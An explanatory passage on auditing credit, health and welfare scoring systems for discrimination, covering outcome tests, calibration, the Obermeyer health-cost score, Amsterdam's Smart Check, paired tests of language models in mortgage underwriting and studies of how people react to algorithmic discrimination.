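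The comparison also fails with an automated lender, because an auditor who holds every input to the score constant will always find that race made no difference. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives redlining as an example. Lenders discriminated by refusing whole neighbourhoods, so a study that compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

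An outcome test compares how decisions turned out for each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea in work from 1957 and applied it to banks in 1993. A lender who is prejudiced against a group will lend to its members only when they are exceptionally safe, so their loans will turn out unusually well. If loans to black borrowers earn more than loans to white borrowers, the lender has probably charged black borrowers too much or held them to a higher standard. A researcher can find this out without knowing what the lender knew.

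Researchers have often compared default rates, which can mislead. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans to 1,000 people in each of two groups. It approves anyone whose risk of default is 15 per cent or less, judges every risk correctly and recovers nothing after a default. To earn 8 per cent on average, it sets the interest rate R for a borrower with risk p so that

(1 − p) × (1 + R) = 1.08

| | Group A | Group B |
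|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a 5 per cent risk, who pay 13.7 per cent interest | 800 | 400 |
| Borrowers with a 15 per cent risk, who pay 27.1 per cent interest | 200 | 600 |
| Default rate | 7 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Lender's return | 8 per cent | 8 per cent |

The lender applied the same limit to everybody, but group B's borrowers default more often because more of them are close to it. Their higher default rate could be mistaken for a sign that the lender was lenient with them. This problem is called inframarginality, and it also made error rates misleading in Hedden's coin case. A double standard would show up among marginal borrowers, the ones the lender only just approved, but the overall default rate includes safer borrowers as well. In the example, marginal borrowers default at 15 per cent in both groups.

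Comparing returns avoids the problem here, because the lender charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to earn 8 per cent on everyone. Now suppose the score is wrong, and the 400 members of group B rated at a 5 per cent risk of default really default at a rate of 7 per cent. The lender still charges them 13.7 per cent interest, so it earns only 5.7 per cent on their loans and 7.1 per cent on group B as a whole. The lower return shows that it charged the group too little for its risk.

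In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that inframarginality can make outcome tests give the wrong answer in practice. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson estimated that marginal mortgage borrowers default 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their own group. They found no sign that marginal borrowers were safer in one group than in another, so their version of Becker's test gave no evidence of prejudice in approvals.

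Researchers usually can't tell which borrowers were marginal, so Gaebler and Goel look for two signs together, a group that gets loans less often and repays them more often. In one of their illustrations, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and 71 per cent of one group's borrowers repay compared with 64 per cent of the other's. Judged by repayment alone, the lender would seem stricter with the group that repays more. But that group also gets loans more often, so the combined test does not count the difference as evidence of discrimination.

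To see why the combination works, suppose the lender is no stricter with group B than with group A. If group B's applicants are safer, they will get loans at least as often as group A's. If they are riskier, those who get loans will repay no more often than group A's borrowers. So if group B gets loans less often and repays them more often, it must have faced a stricter standard.

The proof requires that the share of applicants from group B steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. This condition can fail when a lender can tell good risks from bad ones more easily in one group. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a single cut-off gives loans to 38 per cent of one group, of whom 67 per cent repay, and 50 per cent of the other, of whom 62 per cent repay. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination. They found that the condition held approximately in data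 on online loans, law school admissions, bail and police searches. But thin credit files make some groups' risks harder to judge, so a credit auditor should check the condition before relying on the test.

### Returns at an online lender

Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, compared returns at a large, unnamed US online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The lender gave them records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and all the variables its risk model used. The lender had no record of race or sex, so it estimated sex from first names and race with BISG, a formula based on surname and address.

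To measure profit, the researchers used the internal rate of return. This is the annual rate r at which the borrower's payments are worth as much as the sum lent:

loan = payment₁ / (1 + r)^(1/12) + payment₂ / (1 + r)^(2/12) + …

They added up the payments for each group before solving for r. A borrower with a 70 per cent chance of being black contributed 70 per cent of her loan and payments to the total for black borrowers.

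| | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4 per cent | 20.2 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| Hispanic | 12.4 per cent | 20.3 per cent | 8.3 to 8.8 per cent |
| White | 10.7 per cent | 19.4 per cent | 8.3 to 8.8 per cent |
| Asian | 10.6 per cent | 19.1 per cent | 8.3 to 8.8 per cent |
| Men | 11.8 per cent | 19.7 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Women | 10.5 per cent | 19.6 per cent | 9.1 per cent |

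Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 points higher than white borrowers, but the extra interest did not cover the lender's extra losses. They also paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers, despite defaulting more often. An auditor who compared only interest rates would have concluded that the lender treated black borrowers badly, but comparing returns leads to the opposite conclusion. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same rate, so the lender earned more from them.

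Coots and colleagues considered three explanations for the differences, one of which was that the lender dislikes risk. The lender in the earlier example wanted 8 per cent from everybody, but a cautious lender may want a higher return on risky loans. Caution could explain the lower returns on loans to black borrowers and men if these groups were safer than others. But according to the lender's own records, its target returns were among the highest for these groups, and it also lost more of the money it lent them. Caution should have raised the returns on their loans, so it cannot explain the shortfall.

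Another possibility was that black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. The researchers examined a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, in which only 14.7 per cent of approved applicants took the loan. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for, and the gaps between groups remained. The estimate is rough because it relies on a formula fitted to people who borrowed, and most of the approved applicants did not take the loan.

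The remaining explanation was that the lender had misjudged risk. Comparing its predictions with actual defaults would test this directly, but the lender withheld its risk score. Coots and colleagues therefore built their own model from the same inputs, without race or sex. It predicted default accurately for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women.

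A rebuilt model may differ from the lender's, so the researchers also used the interest rates the lender had charged, which should rise with its estimate of risk. Among people paying the same rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This is better evidence about the lender than the rebuilt model is, because the lender set the rates.

When the researchers added race and sex to their model, its predictions matched actual defaults in every group. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.667. Using the new model would lower the approval rate by about 3 percentage points for black applicants and raise it by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. A US lender could not legally use such a model.

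It is not clear why the permitted variables fail to capture all of the difference in risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in how much help they can get from friends and relatives when money runs short. Bakker and colleagues' survey of young adults also suggests this. Coots and colleagues also cite research in which business credit scores underestimated the risk of minority owners and consumer credit scores overestimated the risk of women.

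Returns depend on luck as well as pricing. Borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, which no model built in 2019 could have predicted. If the pandemic hit black borrowers' jobs harder, the lender would have earned less from them even if its score had been right when it made the loans. But Bakker and colleagues found the same error in a national credit score with pre-pandemic data, so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

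Black borrowers got favourable terms only in the sense that they paid less than their group's risk would justify. Comparing returns tests calibration in money terms, but not balance. A black borrower who made every payment may still have paid more than a white borrower who did the same. Returns also cover only people who got loans. A lender that rejected half of its qualified black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would earn the same returns from every group.

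### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Profit is a reasonable measure for judging a lender's prices, because lenders lend to make money. But some scores predict something other than what they are meant to identify, and the best-known example comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. These programs don't have places for everyone, so hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients.

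Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used score, calculated without using race, at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for a care-management programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

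The researchers compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney problems. The count of conditions may understate the gap, since the records include only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed.

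The score was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, and it was roughly calibrated for both black and white patients. At the median score, care for black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. However, the score seriously understated how ill black patients were.

The two results are consistent because black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Trust may also matter, as Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a black doctor.

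Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each illness in group A and $1,500 in group B. A score that predicts costs perfectly will give the same rating, $6,000, to a group A member with three illnesses and a group B member with four. A better model or more data would not help, since the prediction is already perfect. The score would pass calibration and balance tests as long as the auditor used cost as the outcome. To detect the bias, an auditor needs a separate measure of illness, which is what the score is meant to reflect.

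To estimate how many patients were affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the marginal patients of each race were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital could not match this result, because the simulation used health records from the same year that the score was meant to predict.

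For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 14.1 per cent |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2 per cent | 13.0 per cent | 21.0 per cent |
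| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 per cent | 14.8 per cent | 26.7 per cent |

Changing the target nearly doubled the black share of the patients selected, without adding race to the model or imposing a fairness rule. The patients selected under the new target accounted for somewhat less of the total cost and somewhat more of the illness. Doctors' judgement had done much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

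The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers began working unpaid with the company to put such changes into a future version. This reduction was measured on past records, so it does not show that more black patients received care.

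The choice of target can disadvantage borrowers too. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender whose staff decided whether to approve each loan. The lender judged its staff by short-run defaults, although it wanted long-run profit. People with irregular incomes may miss an early payment and still be profitable customers over time.

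The lender assigned first-time applicants to staff by rotation, which let the researchers measure profit on marginal borrowers. Suppose a strict employee approves 70 of every 100 applicants and a lenient one approves 80. Since rotation gives both the same mix of applicants, any difference in total profit must come from the ten extra loans. If the lenient employee's applicants bring in £1,500 more, a marginal loan earns £150 on average.

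By this method, marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born ones, and older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. Profits from men and women did not differ. The staff had therefore held immigrants and older people to a stricter standard than long-run profit would justify. But when the researchers used short-run default as the outcome, the bias disappeared. Staff were doing what the lender rewarded them for, and prejudice would not easily explain why the bias appeared in long-run profit but not in short-run default.

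Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model trained to predict long-run profit would remove this bias and earn the lender over 21 per cent more per applicant. A model trained on short-run default would presumably have had the same bias as the staff. Long-run profit is still the lender's goal, and a high-cost loan can be profitable even if it leaves the borrower worse off.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

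Amsterdam's city government tried to find and correct bias in a score before relying on it. Its Smart Check model rated welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, though a flag did not mean refusal. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model used 15 variables, including assets and past benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

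The target for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was a problem from the start. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by an investigative newsroom, notes that the city admitted its label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice.

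The audit's figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on the measure of fairness:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6 per cent | 53.0 per cent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7 per cent | 17.7 per cent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9 per cent | 43.9 per cent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6 per cent | 33.3 per cent |

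Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Based on these figures, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others needed investigation, and Chouldechova's formula predicts this conflict between measures when the rates differ. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

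The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

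To correct the model, the city gave more weight in the training data to Western nationals who had needed investigation and to non-Western nationals who had not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In internal tests it also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew too.

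The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. Neither claim proved true in the pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the original pattern.

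Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which makes sense for a model trained on data with so many suspicious cases. It found the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. With three times as many wrong flags for each sex, chance would be a poor explanation. Whether or not chance explains the reversal, the reweighting had removed the bias only in the data that the city used to check it.

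Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which would leave no direct comparison for that period. The city ended the experiment in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased. It had spent roughly €500,000 on the experiment, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

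### Who lets auditors in

Such audits need consent from someone, but not always from the company that built the score. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that used the score and contacted the score's manufacturer only after they had finished. Coots and colleagues needed the lender's cooperation, and the lender withheld the risk score they most wanted to check. A lender that expects an embarrassing result can refuse to take part, so the firms that researchers get to study may treat people better than other firms do.

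Amsterdam released its code after a public records request, but privacy law kept it from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for the city to run and received only the totals, so its reporters had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

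Even a thorough audit covers only one organisation. Bartlett, Morse and Stanton, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied the wider US mortgage market and found that even algorithmic lenders discriminated against minority borrowers on price, though 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders did. They suggest that lenders charge more where competition is weak or where borrowers are less likely to shop around. Their findings do not contradict those of Coots's study, which Bartlett co-wrote. A lender will earn too little from its loans if it underestimates a group's risk, and too much if it takes advantage of borrowers who don't compare offers.

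## Paired applications: changing one detail and watching the decision

Even with a lender's full records, an auditor has to compare different people, who may differ in ways the records don't show. A paired test avoids this problem by presenting the same application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name. If the decision changes, that detail made the difference. Researchers have recently run such tests on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They asked the models to approve or refuse mortgages, and the results depended heavily on which detail they changed.

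### From résumés to loan files

In the best-known paired test, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

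An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the researchers could only compare averages. A language model has no memory of the previous file, and researchers can set it to give the same answer whenever it receives the same text. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that this makes the effect of a detail directly observable for each applicant:

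effect of race = G(black, rest of file) − G(white, rest of file)

Here G stands for the model's answer, for example an interest rate.

An early study of this kind was *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six copies of each, combining three credit scores with two race labels, black and white. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to decide on all 6,000. In a later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), they also tried weaker signals of race. The table combines results from the 2025 version with figures from Bowen and colleagues' 2026 slides.

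| Signal of race | Approval rate, black version relative to white | Interest rate, black version relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Typically black or white name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City with the most or fewest black residents in the state | −0.3 points (may be chance) | +0.06 points |

### A test of names

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England found no gap in mortgage decisions when they changed only the applicant's name. They invented 1,500 applications, each with a credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They gave each application one of 15 typically white names and then one of 15 typically black names. Their main model was the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It had to answer with a single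 letter, for approve or deny.

| | Black name approved | Black name refused |
|---|---|---|
| White name approved | 397 | 12 |
| White name refused | 10 | 1,081 |

McNemar's test, the usual method for such a table, ignores the 1,478 pairs in which both versions got the same answer, since they cannot favour either group. It asks whether the remaining 22 lean to one side. If race makes no difference, each flipped decision is as likely to favour the black name as the white one, like a coin toss. With b and c for the two kinds of flip, the test calculates

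χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 10)² / (12 + 10) = 0.18

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so 0.18 is no evidence of a gap. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion, because 22 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83 per cent of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact calculation too cautious and prefer either the simple formula or a compromise between the two. With either of those methods the chance is roughly 67 per cent, which is still no evidence of a gap.

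Pairing makes the test very sensitive. If the flips had split 18 to 4, approval rates would have differed by less than one percentage point, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 tries. Comparing 1,500 applicants with 1,500 different ones could not have distinguished a gap that small from chance.

The test measures only whether one group does worse overall. The two groups came out almost even, but in 22 cases the name decided whether the applicant got a mortgage.

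### Changing the neighbourhood

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, left out names and changed the neighbourhood. They started with real applications from 2023 for homes in five US states, in census tracts where at least half the residents were black or Hispanic, or at least 30 per cent were Asian. For each application, they looked for a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with an income level within 10 per cent of the original tract's. This produced 8,373 pairs.

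Both versions gave the model the same applicant income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents from minority groups. The researchers tested four open models, which anyone can download and run, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran every pair with no special instruction and then with three different instructions to be fair. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-area version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

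| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Without any special instruction, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-area version significantly more often in all 15 combinations. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7 per cent of applications in the original Hispanic-area version and 34.0 per cent in the white-area version. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which its developers had adapted for financial work, had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen had them in 11. Mistral had small but significant gaps in only two.

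These gaps probably overstate what ordinary applicants would face, because real lenders had refused every application in the sample. Bowen and colleagues found that race mattered more for weak applications. The 8.5-point gap they measured rose to 13.3 points for applicants with credit scores about 60 points below average.

The instructions had no consistent effect. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but slightly increased it for Qwen. Bowen and colleagues had much more success with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60 per cent. A reminder of the lending laws worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap.

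One possible explanation is where the instruction appeared. Bowen and colleagues put theirs directly before the questions. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, the background instructions that precede a user's request, and used a text format the models had not been trained on. They acknowledge that this may have changed how strongly the instructions affected the models. A lender could reasonably try a fairness instruction, but would have to test it with the model and format it used.

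### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which can tell them what to fix or dispute. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked each model to choose from the nine standard reasons lenders use in their mortgage reports. They then compared the reasons in pairs where the model had refused both versions, so that they were comparing reasons given to the same applicant.

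Mistral showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in the reasons it gave. In Hispanic areas of New York, it refused 20.9 per cent of both versions. Where it refused both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-area version and 2.56 for the white-area one. It chose "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to correct or challenge, for 51.3 per cent of the minority-area versions and 7.7 per cent of the white-area ones. These percentages come from fewer than 80 applications, but the same pattern was significant in 11 of the 15 combinations.

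Llama-Open-Finance-8B listed credit history as a reason for 52.6 per cent of refused applications from black areas of Georgia and 45.9 per cent of their white-area versions, although the applications contained none. Llama-3.1-8B listed collateral more often for minority areas, even though the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions.

Instructions to be fair sometimes made the reasons vaguer. When the researchers told Qwen to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it gave fewer reasons for refusals in black areas of Illinois than in the matching white areas. But it chose "Other" for 68.1 per cent of refusals in the black areas, compared with 41.7 per cent in the white areas. Across all four models, the number of combinations with a significant gap in "Other" rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

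The models' reasons also had little in common with the real lenders' reasons. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. If a lender's only reason was debt and a model's reasons were debt, collateral and "Other", the overlap would be one third. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, and for three models the average was slightly lower for the minority-area version.

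The models wrote their reasons after the decision, so the reasons may not show what led to it, and a reason with no basis in the file certainly cannot. But a lender that copied unfounded reasons into a refusal letter would misinform the applicant, and checking approval rates alone would not catch the error.

### Why the two tests disagree

The two studies used different models, but that cannot fully explain why Agarwal and colleagues found large gaps and Tripathy and Buckmann found none. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the neighbourhood test, but it treated the two groups alike when Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their name test on it.

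One likely reason is that a name is a weak signal. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested several signals of race in requests for medical, legal and salary advice. When a note stated that the user was black, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger GPT-5.2 identified the user's race 99 per cent of the time. When the signal was a typically black name, Llama did so 5 to 11 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 9 to 36 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues gave their models the minority share of the neighbourhood as a number, so the models did not have to infer it. Bowen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the approval gap fell from 8.5 points with a label to 1.3 with a name.

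However, weak signals do not fully explain the results. A 1.3-point gap in 1,500 pairs would have meant about 20 more refusals for black names than for white ones, and Tripathy and Buckmann found two. Tonneau and colleagues also found that different signals of the same race produced gaps in opposite directions in eight of their nine combinations of model and task. They calculate that in about a third of cases, an audit using a single signal would find a different direction of racial bias from the one most signals produce.

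The files differed as well. Tripathy and Buckmann included a credit score, but Agarwal and colleagues did not, because the public mortgage records omit it. A model with less financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. Cook and Kazinnik provide some evidence for this from 197 simulated applicants. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only a credit score and the applicant's race, it charged black applicants 0.59 percentage points more interest on average. When it was also given income, debts and loan details, the difference fell to 0.05 points. In a larger Llama model, however, the difference grew from 0.13 to 0.32 points.

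Neither 2026 study shows which difference mattered most. To find out, researchers could add a credit score to the neighbourhood files and test names and neighbourhoods on the same model, in the same format.

### Racial signals behind equal decisions

A model can make equal decisions without ignoring race. Before it answers, a language model passes the text through a series of calculations called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann compared these numbers for the two versions of each application. In Gemma, the average difference between the numbers for black and white names grew through almost all the layers, then nearly disappeared in the last one.

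The researchers tested whether this difference could affect decisions by amplifying it and adding it back during the calculation. They started with 32 applications that Gemma had approved under white names. When they pushed the internal numbers strongly enough towards the black-name pattern, Gemma refused nearly all of these applications. Pushing refused applications with black names towards the white-name pattern rarely produced an approval. In a version of Qwen, approvals under black names were the easiest to overturn, so the direction of the effect depends on the model. Llama's answers became incoherent, which left its result unclear.

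Tripathy and Buckmann also compared names within the same race. Those differences were much smaller and overturned far fewer decisions when amplified, which suggests that the signal is related to race, not just to swapping one word for another. But the comparison is imperfect, because amplifying a smaller difference by the same factor also produces a smaller change.

The experiment shows that Gemma retains information about race that could change its decisions, but not that it does so in normal use, when nobody amplifies the information. The results from the 1,500 pairs suggest that it doesn't. Still, a model might pass a paired test with one set of instructions and fail with another, so Tripathy and Buckmann want auditors to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

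Cook and Kazinnik intervened in the opposite direction, counteracting the racial signal inside several models, and reduced the gaps in loan terms by about a third on average. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not provide.

### Did only race change?

A name can suggest age, sex or social class as well as race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to favor applicants with more popular names and names associated with women and older people, as well as stereotypically white names. If the black names in a test are also rarer, a gap could partly reflect their rarity. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from names, but that does not show whether language models do. Using many names for each group, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, prevents one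 unusual name from driving the result, but a trait that most of a group's names share could still affect it.

The neighbourhood test faces a similar objection, since areas with different racial make-up may also differ in house prices or job losses. But the models were given only each area's income and minority share. Agarwal and colleagues had matched the areas on income, though small remaining differences could explain part of the gap. A model that inferred falling house prices from a high minority share would be using race as a proxy for risk, much as lenders did when they redlined neighbourhoods. The objection therefore affects how to explain the gap more than whether the gap is acceptable.

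Evidence that race predicts default would not make the models' decisions lawful, because a US lender may not charge someone more for being black. Bakker and colleagues did find that black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in late payments between black and white borrowers across 1,000 real mortgages, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is compatible with a rate among black borrowers anywhere from 7 points lower to 9 points higher.

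### From test models to real lending

These experiments do not show how lenders' current systems treat applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard credit scorers and usually predict less accurately than established methods on data in tables. Lenders are more likely to use them to read documents and pass information to a conventional model. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models for mortgage decisions, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their own experiment as a worst case.

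Both 2026 studies also used small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models are not necessarily fairer. Bowen and colleagues tested eight commercial and open models in 2024, and the more advanced of the two from Anthropic had a wider approval gap than the simpler one. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests newer models on mortgage processing tasks, found that names strongly affected how models identified money transfers from abroad, a job closer to what a lender might delegate. On average, seven models classified 15.7 per cent of transfers from people with English names as foreign, compared with 74.0 per cent for people with non-English names. An applicant could face extra questions because a model mistook a relative's domestic transfer for a foreign one.

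A paired test gives both versions of an applicant the same credit score and debts, so it also misses any unfairness that has already affected those details. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper published by the Philadelphia Fed, found that risk factors like these explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals, leaving only 1 to 2 percentage points. Factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of that remaining gap.

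An ordinary scorecard would pass a name test because its formula doesn't use the name. If someone changed the name on Dana's application, her score would still be 640. Both scores would leave out her five years of rent payments, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

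## Experiments on people who use or judge scores

A loan officer who has already seen Dana's credit score of 640 might not ask about her rent, and so might not learn that she has paid it on time for five years. Experiments by psychologists and economists show that people generally object less to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and that they give extra weight to information presented as a number. Professionals often ignore automated advice, but their own biases can then affect their decisions.

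### Discrimination without an apparent motive

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), ran eight studies on how people react to biased hiring. In the main version, participants read about an invented technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where each applicant received one to five stars. Some participants read that a personnel specialist had systematically given women fewer stars, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm had.

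| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Participants | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated | 230 | 80 | 89 |
| The screener was objective | 230 | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice motivated the screener | 770 | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company | 458 | 65 | 60 (may be chance) |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 225 | 49 | 67 |

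The 12-point difference in outrage at the discrimination equals 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 62 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations, in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

Effects of this size are easy to miss. The first 240 people in the outrage study showed no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more than 500 others. Adding participants after seeing the data makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, and five further studies found the same effect.

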